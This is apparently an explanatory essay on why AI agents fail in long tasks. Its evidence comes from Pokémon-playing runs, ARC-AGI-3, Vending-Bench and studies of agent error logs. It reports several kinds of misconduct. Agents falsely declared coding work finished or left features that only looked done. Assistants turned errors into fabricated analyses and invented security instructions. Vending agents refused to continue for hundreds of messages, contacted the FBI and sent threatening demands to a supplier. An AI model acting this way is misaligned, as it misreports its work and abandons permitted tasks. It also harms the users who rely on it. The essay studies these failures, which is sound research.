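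The harness caused some of the early failures. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving the model with only its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

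This result seems to conflict with o3's, which did badly because it remembered too much. The difference may be that preserved reasoning contains the doubts and evidence behind a conclusion, which a short note usually leaves out, or that newer models are better at rejecting their own mistakes. OpenAI didn't count false beliefs, and much of the gain may come from true discoveries that the model no longer had to make again.

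In the best recent runs, GPT-6 Astra with the provider adapter used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, ARC Prize reports. An agent can't do that while spending hundreds of actions on a mistaken theory, as Opus 4.7 did. But these games are short and deterministic, and failing a level is a fairly clear sign that something is wrong. An agent in Silph Co. could go weeks without a comparable signal.

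### An error message becomes a news report

False beliefs also spread through written records outside games. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, maintains a knowledge base and sends messages to its user. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system failed while its automated checks reported no problem. In four of them, the system turned an error into plausible false content.

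One false belief began with a malformed character in text collected from the web, which caused a request to a language model to fail with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". A faulty script saved that message where the next job expected summaries of the day's notes. The model running that job had instructions to find connections across the notes, and it wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

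In another incident, the harness stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it was following up on the alert and gave invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. A third model received an unlabeled list of relevant research papers. It inferred that the user's project had been released and announced a version that existed only in an internal log.

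In the remaining case, a simple script presented leftover headings as a finished review and recorded that a model had written it. No model invented anything there, so a more capable one wouldn't have helped. In the other three, Wu blames the system for supplying polluted context and argues that the models behaved as their training would predict. That seems too generous to the models. A careful reader could have recognised "Bad JSON" as a technical error, and a stronger model might have too. The assistant mainly used Qwen3-235B, and Wu doesn't report rerunning the incidents with other models.

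People reading the messages caught about 70% of all the silent failures. Automated tests caught almost none, partly because Wu included only failures that the tests had missed. The fabrications lasted for hours or days. All the incidents come from one system, and Wu and an AI assistant classified them without independent labellers, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

Silent failures are also common in software agents. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 170 of them in 1,030 logs from seven agent frameworks, and traced how omitting a security measure at one stage affected later stages. These failures were omissions rather than invented facts, but here too, later stages built on faulty work that the usual checks had missed.

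The longest failure in Wu's collection lasted 60 days and resembles the Trashed House. A backup kept failing because the operating system denied the program access to a disk. The tools used to investigate were also denied access, and their empty results were recorded as normal. Wu fixed the record-keeping by making "access denied" and "nothing found" separate entries. A game agent could likewise distinguish "searched, no exit" from "entered, back half not seen".

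### Critics and instructions to doubt

In Gemini's harness, a second copy of the model acted as a critic. Every 25 turns, it read the same context as the agent and tried to point out hallucinations and other mistakes. The critic in *Research Notes* ran whenever the harness summarised the context. Its prompt described common ways agents get stuck, and it sometimes got the agent out of simple loops.

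Critics can also adopt the error they are supposed to find. *Research Notes* reports that the critic occasionally repeated hallucinations from the main conversation, though it helped more often than it did harm. *Gemini 2.5* also attributes some of Gemini's fixations to its critic. This is unsurprising when the critic is the same model reading the same false statements. When the critic repeats a false statement, it adds another copy to the context, which the agent may mistake for independent confirmation.

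Giving the critic different evidence should help more than giving it a different title. For example, describing the latest screenshots before reading the notes could help it catch a bed mistaken for a staircase, but not the error about the Tea, because the critic remembers the same remakes. Wu's assistant had a daily reviewer that found real faults, including a fabrication, but it saw only a sample of the text and wrongly reported that a message had been cut short.

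A simpler remedy is to instruct the agent to treat its notes as hypotheses and check them against the screen. In the earlier cave example, this would bring the agent's confidence back down from 99%, so that a failed search could change its mind. But the agent has to apply the instruction when it sees no reason for doubt, and extra prompting of this general kind failed to correct o3.

More specific instructions worked better in *Research Notes*. The models kept contradicting the location display until the prompt sternly told them that it came directly from the game's memory and that they must trust it absolutely. Stern wording also discouraged false map labels, such as an "entrance" on a random piece of ground. These labels were rare but could distract an agent for hundreds of actions. The instructions specified which source to trust or when to write a label, so the agent had less to judge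 for itself.

Doubting every note equally would waste effort. Opus 4.5 used its accurate notes to return straight to the gold teeth, and an agent that distrusted them would have had to search the Safari Zone again. A note can include its source, such as "the guard wants Tea (remembered, not tested)" or "ledge can't be climbed (tried three times)". Wu uses similar labels to mark how credible each piece of added context is. The labels supplement measures that keep error messages and alerts out of the model's input altogether. Instructions not to invent facts are the last safeguard, after the other two.

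Agents can also keep the original evidence. In the winning paper of the 2026 ARC Prize competition, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, the model has a complete history of what it saw and did and can search it with code, Faisal reports. An agent with such a record could look up why it once thought items were worthless. In a maze game with moving guards, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened, according to ARC Prize. Such a program runs the check even when the agent wouldn't start one itself, which is when a critic or a general instruction is least reliable.

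### How often beliefs form and how long they last

The time an agent loses to false beliefs depends on how many it forms and how long each one lasts:

steps lost = number of false beliefs × average steps lost to each

Counting hallucinations in the logs can make an agent look better even when it wastes more steps. For example, an agent that forms ten false beliefs and loses 50 steps to each wastes 500 steps, while one that forms only two but loses 2,000 steps to each wastes 4,000.

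Some improvements reduce the number of false beliefs an agent forms, and others reduce how long those beliefs last. Better vision reduces the number that start as misreadings, and it can also help the agent correct them sooner by making contradictions easier to see. It does little about false beliefs that come from memories of another version. A critic mainly helps the agent drop false beliefs sooner. Labels on notes do the same, because they keep the uncertainty recorded with the claim. An instruction to ignore prior knowledge reduces the number of false beliefs that come from training data, but it also excludes some true ones.

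The evidence that better models hold false beliefs for less time is strongest where the environment quickly contradicts a wrong belief, as in ARC-AGI-3. The progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 in long games also suggests this, but a single false belief, such as the one about items on the ground, can account for much of the time lost in a run.

Researchers could directly measure how long false beliefs last by planting false notes. They could load the same saved game for an older and a newer model, add a note that the guard wants Tea, and count the steps until each model tries something else. They could repeat the test with the note labelled as a guess, and with the false statement copied into the goals and summary, to see how much the wording and the number of copies matter. To measure how often false beliefs form, they could start both models with empty notes and count the new false statements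 that go on to affect an action.

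## Repeating a mistake without noticing it

Like a false belief, every kind of failure does more damage the longer it goes uncorrected. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 8,000 steps outside Erika's gym after overlooking a small tree, and nearly all of that loss came from what it did after this single perceptual error.

To get out of a mistake, an agent must notice that something is wrong, then find and carry out a fix that works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stuck agent has a 5% chance of noticing the problem at each step, and that half of its attempts to fix it succeed. It then stays stuck for 40 steps on average, because 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5) = 40. If the chance of noticing falls to 0.05%, the average rises to 4,000 steps.

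### Mistakes in 2,518 runs

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 agent runs to find where each went wrong. The agent carried out tasks in a text terminal in 1,851 runs, which the paper calls computer use, repaired software in 565 and analysed biological data in 102. The software and terminal runs came from five 2025 models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2. These runs averaged about 30 steps and the longest had 200, which is short compared with a game of Pokémon.

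A step counted as wrong if it was a decision that changed something, the agent had enough evidence to know better, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Human annotators labelled every step of the software and terminal runs. A judge model then sorted the 6,967 wrong steps using 88 predefined categories, such as repeating a failed action or forgetting a sub-goal, and 78 of the categories occurred. Two judge models often disagreed about the exact category but agreed fairly well on ten broader families, so the results for families are more reliable.

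Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. A repeated command is therefore often the result of an earlier error in reasoning or planning. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a program is installed may keep trying to run it.

After a first mistake, the agent never solved the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning. When nothing had visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct. In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no single first mistake.

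### Stretches of correct and wrong steps

In the software runs, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

A simple model turns these figures into expected lengths. It assumes that an agent is always in one of two states, correct or wrong, and that the chance of switching depends only on the current state. If a is the chance of a wrong step after a correct one, and b the chance of a wrong step after a wrong one, then:

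average stretch of correct steps = 1 ÷ a

average stretch of wrong steps = 1 ÷ (1 − b)

long-run share of wrong steps = a ÷ (a + 1 − b)

| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Average stretch of correct steps | 33 | 19 |
| Average stretch of wrong steps | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of wrong steps, predicted | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps, observed | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| 30-step runs with no wrong step, predicted | 40% | 20% |
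| Runs with no wrong step, observed | 54% | 55% |

The predicted and observed shares of wrong steps agree well, but this is almost guaranteed because both come from the same labels. The last two rows are a real test of the model, and it does badly on them.

It also can't describe a long loop. On terminal tasks, it predicts that fewer than 1% of wrong stretches reach ten steps. For an agent to stay outside a gym for 8,000 steps on average, it would need a one in 8,000 chance of leaving at each step.

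The definition of a wrong step explains some of this difference. An agent that walks in circles looking at things may change nothing, so none of its steps would count as wrong. A step can also be correct in itself but build on an earlier mistake, as when an agent carefully tests a program that solves the wrong problem. An agent can therefore return to correct steps without recovering from its mistake.

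### Whether one error causes the next

Errors can follow each other without one causing the next, because hard tasks produce more errors from start to finish. Suppose half of all tasks have no wrong steps, and in the other half every step has a 20% chance of being wrong, whatever came before. After a wrong step, the task must be a hard one, so the next step is wrong 20% of the time. After a correct step, the task could be of either kind, so the next step is wrong only about 9% of the time. Errors would be more than twice as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one.

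The observed counts suggest that this happens. More than half of the terminal runs had no wrong step, whereas the two-state model predicts about a fifth. Runs vary in length, and short runs are more likely to be free of mistakes, but that explains only part of the gap, so mistakes must also have been concentrated in certain runs.

If we leave out the runs with no mistakes, the chance of a wrong step after a correct one rises to roughly 8% in software and 12% on terminal tasks. A wrong step then makes another about five times as likely, instead of 11 to 14 times. This adjustment goes somewhat too far, because some of the excluded runs were just lucky. But it doesn't account for differences in difficulty among the remaining runs or within a single run.

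The labelling method may also have produced clusters. Many of the labels come from a collection assembled for *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026). For each failed run, annotators started from the failing test, found the step that caused the error, and worked back to the decision behind it. This is a sensible way to find a chain of connected mistakes, but it could miss an isolated one. One bad decision can also take several commands to carry out, and all of them may count as wrong.

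Rahman and colleagues had judge models decide whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. New mistakes fell from 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. This supports the idea that earlier mistakes cause later ones, but the judges inferred that link from the logs. A stronger test would change the earlier mistakes and keep the task the same.

### Errors planted in the history

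In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, when answering directly, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

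The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history in which a chosen fraction of the answers were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error couldn't make later answers count as wrong just by carrying through the arithmetic.

Accuracy fell as the fraction of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. With an entirely correct history, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100. But planted errors lowered the accuracy of larger models too, and the effect grew with size. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the likely continuation of a text. After a history full of mistakes, another mistake is a likely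 continuation, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps didn't remove the effect. The difference may come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task instead of for predicting text. The history also omitted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped by making the models work on each turn afresh.

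Other remedies were less successful or less general. Telling models to check their earlier answers helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking filled their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing a model only its last few turns worked better, but this task requires nothing older than the latest total, whereas an agent exploring a cave may need to know which passage it tried 500 steps ago.

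The result for reasoning models is encouraging, but it may not carry over to agents that have to rely on their own history. OpenAI's o3 also reasons before acting, and it still relied on misreadings of the screen for hundreds of actions. Rahman and colleagues observed agents' histories without changing them, so their data can't show whether the result carries over.

Sinha and colleagues also searched labelled failures from three agent benchmarks for signs of self-conditioning. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which asks questions that require tools, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks. These estimates come from observing agents repeat mistakes, so it is again hard to tell whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones or the repetition was a coincidence.

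### Locked in or lacking a skill

An agent may repeat a mistake because it sticks to assumptions and habits from earlier in its history, or because it lacks a skill, such as planning or using tools. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first cause "in-context locking" and the second a "foundational capability gap".

The benchmark has three environments with hidden rules. In one, the agent walks around a grid and works out what five letters do to its score and energy. In another, it transforms sequences of letters, and in the third it breeds alien organisms to discover how they inherit traits. People averaged 26.5 points out of 100, and the best of five models from 2025 averaged 14.3.

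In the genetics laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 crossed blue organisms with white ones, looked at the offspring, and then made the same cross again. It repeated this for dozens of steps, writing nearly identical notes each time. Luo and colleagues attribute such loops to locking, and they attribute poor memory to a missing skill. They say either cause could lead an agent to repeat the same tool error.

As evidence of locking, the paper reports that GLM-4.5's token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next word, fell over the course of a run. Entropy would also fall if the agent had worked out the rules, but GLM-4.5's low scores make that explanation less likely.

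Clearing the context gave better evidence. Extra steps didn't reliably help GLM-4.5, whose score in the grid fell from 7.3 points with 125 steps to 6.6 with 150. It made better use of a larger budget when the harness cleared the conversation as the context filled up and told the agent to reread its notes. The model's weights were the same, so its history must have been part of the problem. But some of the harm may have come from the history's length rather than from false assumptions in it.

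A missing skill would explain another experiment by Luo and colleagues at least as well. GLM-4.5 scored 34.4% of the available points with one hidden rule in the grid and 5.6% with five. They conclude that the length of the task matters more than the difficulty of each rule. But each additional rule adds 20 available points, so those percentages correspond to 6.9 and 5.6 points. The agent also earned about 5.6 points with two, three or four rules. It found roughly the same number of rules however many there were, averaging less than one for every three runs.

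One could distinguish the two causes by giving a fresh copy of the model the same observations without the first agent's conclusions. If the fresh copy succeeds, the first agent was probably locked into its conclusions. Something similar happened by chance at Erika's gym, where Opus 4.5 found the tree almost at once when it returned, so it evidently already had the necessary skill.

### Noticing a mistake without fixing it

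In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents were about as likely to solve the task whether or not their reasoning acknowledged their first mistake. On software tasks, they succeeded in 76% of runs either way. On terminal tasks, they succeeded in 18% of runs when they acknowledged the mistake and 16% when they didn't.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the large difference between the two settings to feedback. In software, a failing test reveals an error and a passing test confirms the fix, while a terminal often provides neither. The comparison probably understates the value of noticing, because a software agent that sees a failing test and repairs the line without comment is counted as not having noticed. Agents may also be most likely to notice their worst mistakes, which are the hardest to fix. Rahman and colleagues treat these results as provisional.

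Allowing more steps also did little for stuck agents. In the runs that Li and colleagues collected, raising the limit from 40 steps to 100 increased Claude Sonnet 4's success rate from 38.0% to 41.7%, and raising it further had no effect. GPT-5 stayed at 47.1% from 40 steps onwards. Ineffective steps made up 40% of the unsuccessful runs and 22% of the successful ones. Agents in the unsuccessful runs found useful information nearly as often, but had trouble turning it into the right action. Some of the remaining tasks may have been too hard for these models.

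Li and colleagues also reran failed tasks with a hint that described where the earlier attempt had gone wrong. Every model's success rate rose, although some of the gain may come from having a second try. If the hint is enough for an agent to succeed, the agent could already correct the mistake but had not noticed it.

Repetition alone is a poor warning sign. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. Programmers run the same test after every change, and an agent that treated this as a loop would abandon good work. The agent has to recognise when it is repeating an action even though nothing relevant has changed.

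Newer models still have trouble finding mistakes, even in another agent's log. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find the first mistake in each failed run. No model found it in more than 26.8% of the software runs or 32.3% of the terminal runs, though GPT-5.5 came within three steps of it in almost half of the software runs. Deciding whether a run had failed was easier, but Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failed software runs, and about two in five of the software runs that GPT-5.5 flagged had no mistake.

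Training helped more than size in finding the first mistake in a run. Scout, a 4-billion-weight model that Rahman and colleagues trained on the labelled runs, did this better than the much larger judges. When Scout chose the best of several attempts at each terminal task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method needs several complete attempts, so it can't help an agent that is stuck in a loop partway through its only game.

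*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) also treats monitoring as a separate category from faulty plans and actions and from misjudging the final outcome. Across about 10,000 runs by seven models, some failure patterns recurred in different benchmarks and model families, and the paper attributes them to weak abilities such as self-correction and keeping track of the current state. Three of the models are Qwen3 versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Comparing models from one family reduces the influence of differences in training, but even the largest of these is far smaller than the models that play Pokémon. The results from Scout and from the planted errors both suggest that a larger model doesn't necessarily monitor itself better.

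### Loops on the Claude stream

When playing Pokémon, Opus 4.5 left short loops sooner than earlier Claude models. Viewers saw it notice more often that the same events were recurring in its context, and then try something else. Unlike Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Mt. Moon, it circled Vermilion City only a few times before walking to the dock.

Viewers formed this impression early in the run, when Opus 4.5 had taken about 49,000 steps and had not yet had its longest delay, in the mansion on Cinnabar Island. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* reported two months later that many of the first conclusions about the model were out of date.

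An agent can recognise a loop only if its context or notes include the previous pass. A walk around a building is short enough to fit in the context. A search of an eleven-floor office can take more steps than the context holds, and a floor the agent has already searched will then look new unless its notes mention it. Better loop detection within the context therefore does little to catch the longest loops.

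For the same reason, a change to the harness may have helped Opus 4.7 notice when it was repeating itself. The change let it run away from random battles in fewer steps, which left more room in the context for the puzzles. One comment on *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokemon* suggests that this mattered more in Victory Road than the new zoom tool. Hershey had also removed the critic that used to help Claude out of loops, which worked against Opus 4.7.

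Opus 4.7 was also more willing than Opus 4.5 to leave a problem and return to it, as it did in Silph Co. Leaving limits the time wasted on a mistake and lets the agent look again with a different context, though it doesn't correct the mistake. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 devises ways to check its own work before reporting back, but doesn't say how often. *On Getting Unstuck* attributes Claude's eventual success to gradual improvements in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, but notes that Claude still got stuck often.

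Agents have probably become better at noticing when they repeat a mistake, at least when the repetition is within their context. The viewers' reports support this, and METR counted fewer repeated actions with o1 than with GPT-4. Agents have clearly become better at correcting mistakes where feedback is quick, as in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. The evidence that correction has improved is weaker for long games, where an agent may know that its approach has failed and still not find a better one. Opus 4.7 spent nearly a day on one boulder in Victory Road, even though its notes showed the right direction.

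## Dropping plans and stopping too early

An agent that isn't making progress has to decide whether to continue. Opus 4.7 was right to keep working on the boulder puzzle in Victory Road, because the puzzle had a solution and nothing elsewhere in the game would have helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet should have changed its approach to Mt. Moon long before it repeated the same loop 100 times.

### Giving up and carrying on

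An agent can give up on something that would have worked by stopping the whole task, declaring it finished when it isn't, or switching to another task and leaving the original half done. The opposite error is to persist with a plan that can't succeed.

An agent that can't judge its own progress can drop workable plans less often only by persisting with hopeless ones more often, and vice versa. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workable plan has a 1% chance of succeeding at each step and a hopeless plan has none. Because the agent can't tell them apart, it gives every plan the same number of steps.

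| Steps allowed per plan | Workable plans dropped | Steps wasted on each hopeless plan |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 50 |
| 100 | 37% | 100 |
| 300 | 5% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 500 |

A more patient agent drops fewer workable plans but wastes more time on hopeless ones. Better judgement reduces both problems. Suppose an agent allows each plan 300 steps but reviews it once, after 50 steps, if it is unfinished. At that review, the agent rejects 90% of hopeless plans and wrongly rejects 5% of workable ones. Overall, it drops about 8% of workable plans and wastes an average of 75 steps on each hopeless one, which is far better than using a fixed limit of 100 steps.

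An agent faces a similar choice when deciding whether a task is finished. If it accepts the first sign of success, it will hand over incomplete work. But if no sign of success is enough, it will still be testing a program hours after the program started working.

### Coding agents that declare success

In 2025, Anthropic had agents build software over many sessions, each starting with an empty context window. Anthropic's summary of the findings, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, describes agents that tried to build everything at once and ran out of context midway, leaving broken, undocumented code. In other cases, an agent in a later session saw the existing progress and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked from start to finish.

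An agent may mistakenly declare the work finished because a new session finds a program that runs and has no memory of what earlier sessions left out. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) describes Anthropic's remedy, in which an initial agent set up a list of features, a progress file and a record of code versions. Later sessions added to the program in small increments and tested it in a web browser. With the list, an agent can look up what remains instead of guessing from how the program looks, though it can still mark a feature as done when it doesn't work.

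Claude Sonnet 4.5 also began to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behaviour Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Summarising the older material didn't solve this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history and could still cut the work short. The harness therefore had to clear the context completely and hand over to a new agent. This worked, but it made each run slower and more complicated and used more tokens.

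Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early in the same harness, and that the resets had become "dead weight". Anthropic's account of its coding harness reports only that Opus 4.5 "largely" removed the behavior. The developers dropped the resets and let the agent work in one continuous session with automatic summarisation.

The behavior disappeared while the harness stayed the same, which is unusually good evidence that the model caused the failure. Anthropic doesn't publish how often either model stopped early, so the size of the change is unknown.

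### Features with nothing behind them

Opus 4.5 could keep working to the end of a session and still deliver something that didn't work. Anthropic asked it to build a program for making simple video games, with editors for levels and characters and a mode for playing the games. When Opus 4.5 worked alone, the characters appeared but nothing responded to the controls. The code connecting the characters to the game was broken, and the interface gave no indication of this.

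A more elaborate harness divided the job between three agents. One expanded the request into a plan with 16 features, one wrote the code, and one tested the program by clicking through it as a user would. Before each stage, the coding agent and the testing agent agreed on the criteria for finishing it. One stage had 27 criteria, mostly for the level editor. The game was playable, although a wall too high to jump over blocked one level. The run cost more than 20 times as much as the solo attempt.

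The tester also judged poorly at first, finding real faults but then reasoning that they weren't serious and approving the work. Anthropic had to revise the tester's instructions several times. Even so, making a separate tester sceptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work, which it tended to praise even when a person could see it was mediocre.

Claude Opus 4.6 needed less of this structure. It built a browser-based music production program and worked coherently for more than two hours without the division into stages that Opus 4.5 had needed. But the tester found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline, although the plan explicitly required this. In a later round, the tester found that the record button switched on and off but didn't capture any sound from the microphone.

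A button like that is false completion on a small scale, because the agent drops one feature rather than the whole project and leaves something in its place that looks finished. Newer models also take on larger projects, which have more features to leave incomplete. Anthropic tried only a few projects and didn't calculate a failure rate per feature.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Claude 3.7 Sonnet began Pokémon Red. The blogger justismills notes that it set out to name its first creature Sprout but stopped typing partway through, so the creature was named Sprou.

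### Digging out of caves

Giving up does much more harm when it erases progress. When earlier Claude models were confused, they tended to use Dig to escape from a cave, which reset the cave's puzzles. They remembered so little of what they had worked out that they often took a long time to get back to where they had been.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cave takes 500 steps to cross and the agent has a 0.5% chance of digging out at each step. Its chance of getting through on each attempt is about 8%, so it needs about 12 attempts on average. If it could leave and later resume from the same place, digging out just as often would add little more than the walk back.

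Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to flee from caves. Google's technical report uses the term "agent panic" for a pattern in the model's text and actions. When its creatures were low on health or had few moves left, the model repeatedly wrote that it needed to heal the team or escape. Its play also got worse, and for long stretches it stopped using its pathfinding tool. Retreating can be sensible when the team is close to defeat, but getting out safely is harder without that tool. Google observed the repeated reasoning and the poor play together, which doesn't show whether the reasoning caused the poor play or difficult situations caused both.

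An agent can give up too early and persist with a bad plan at the same time. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrongly added "cleared Mt. Moon" to its list of achievements, it used the black-out strategy whenever it was inside the cave, deliberately letting all its creatures faint. justismills counted at least eight of these defeats in a row. Each time, Claude abandoned a cave it could have crossed and continued with a plan that couldn't get it to the next city.

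Claude stuck with the plan because each defeat sent it to the healing centre, which it believed was beyond the cave, so it counted the defeats as progress. It had a file devoted to the strategy, and the critic that was supposed to catch its errors agreed that it had already crossed Mt. Moon. An agent with a correct list of its achievements would have recognised the first defeat as a setback.

### Opus 4.7 leaves and comes back

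Opus 4.7 was quick to leave dungeons when it had difficulty, although it could have solved many of them on its first visit. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, it went to fetch Flash, which it didn't need because its harness marked the walkable squares even in the dark. Viewers thought it would have got through sooner if it had persisted. It also used many steps moving back and forth between dungeons.

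Dropping plans also helped Opus 4.7. Changing tactics within a puzzle kept it from repeating the same failed attempt, and leaving Silph Co. let it return later and understand the door it had misread. It also prepared better after a setback. When it narrowly lost to the final opponent, it bought healing items before trying again and remembered to use one in the deciding battle.

Leaving makes sense when something elsewhere could help, such as an item, a stronger team or a fresh look at a misread screen. A boulder puzzle contains everything the player needs to solve it, so leaving is useful only if the agent has settled on a wrong idea. Opus 4.7 often seems to have left because it was struggling, without working out whether it lacked anything it needed.

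It's unclear whether Opus 4.7 gave up more readily than Opus 4.6. One account of the run describes frequent switching between dungeons, while another found Opus 4.7 slightly more stubborn. Both could be right, because an agent can leave dungeons often and still spend nearly a day on one boulder. Leaving a dungeon set Opus 4.7 back less than it had set back Opus 4.6, because its notes on solved puzzles let it repeat them efficiently when it returned.

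### Closing a business that could still trade

Pokémon has no deadline, so an agent that gives up can usually try again. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test from the company Andon Labs, shows what happened when early models gave up on a business. Each model started with $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agent looked for suppliers with a search engine, ordered goods by email and directed a second agent, which filled the machine, set prices and collected cash. A formula determined sales from the prices, the weather, the season and the day of the week.

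Each run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most models had five runs. The agent received the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and could store notes in three kinds of memory.

No single job was difficult, but every model had runs that failed, usually after the same mistake. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine and got an error because the storeroom was empty. Waiting for the delivery notice would have solved the problem.

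In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run, the agent searched for a support team that didn't exist and then announced that it was closing the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent reported a financial crime to the FBI. The harness kept prompting it to continue, but it refused for nearly 700 messages, saying the business was dead. It had paid $24 in fees and still had $476, enough to cover the fee for another 238 days.

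Similar misunderstandings led to different behavior in other runs. In one, Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location and looked into permits for a new one, when the real problem was that it didn't know how to stock the machine. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku decided that a supplier had taken its money without delivering and sent demands every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked the storeroom only once, too early. Checking the stock again would have prevented much of the damage from Sonnet's closure, its search for a new site and Haiku's threats.

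Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure and produced useless replies for more than 750 messages. It eventually looked at its inbox and noticed the date on a delivery email. It then restocked the machine and made some sales, so it had been able to continue all along.

### Whether a full context caused the breakdowns

The limited context could have caused these failures, since an agent loses its oldest messages once the history exceeds 30,000 tokens. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model stopped selling with the average day its context filled up.

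| Model | Average final worth | Worst run | Context full (day) | Sales stopped (day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 52 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 57 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 32 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 111 | 25 |

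The correlation between the two dates was only 0.167 across these seven models and two others. Backlund and Petersson take this as evidence that a growing context alone does not explain the decline.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which appears to have had a single run, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even that wouldn't show that a full context causes failure. If an agent uses fewer messages per day, its context fills on a later date and its run ends on a later date, so the two dates should rise together even if a full context doesn't cause failure.

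The individual cases are more persuasive. Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its context was full, so lost messages can't have been the reason. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse than agents with less. Forgetting may have contributed to some late failures, but the misread deliveries happened while the relevant email was still in context.

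### The same business in 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. It simulates a full year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The best models still use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of the decline that affected every model in 2025.

The published scores also rule out early collapses. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 over five runs, with a margin of $1,074. If one of those runs had ended near the initial $500, the margin would have been at least $3,750 if it is a standard error, and larger if it is a standard deviation. The same calculation rules out such a run for the other nine models at the top of the leaderboard that Andon Labs published with these scores. In 2025, even the best model lost money in at least one run.

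The new version also provides reminders, better note-taking tools and a clearer explanation of how the agent is scored, which make misunderstandings less likely. Better models therefore don't explain all of the improvement. But the suppliers are less reliable than before, which gives the agent more setbacks to misinterpret, and the agent has to keep going for much longer.

A low final balance doesn't show what went wrong. Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It might have stopped trading or traded all year at bad prices. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, says more generally that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

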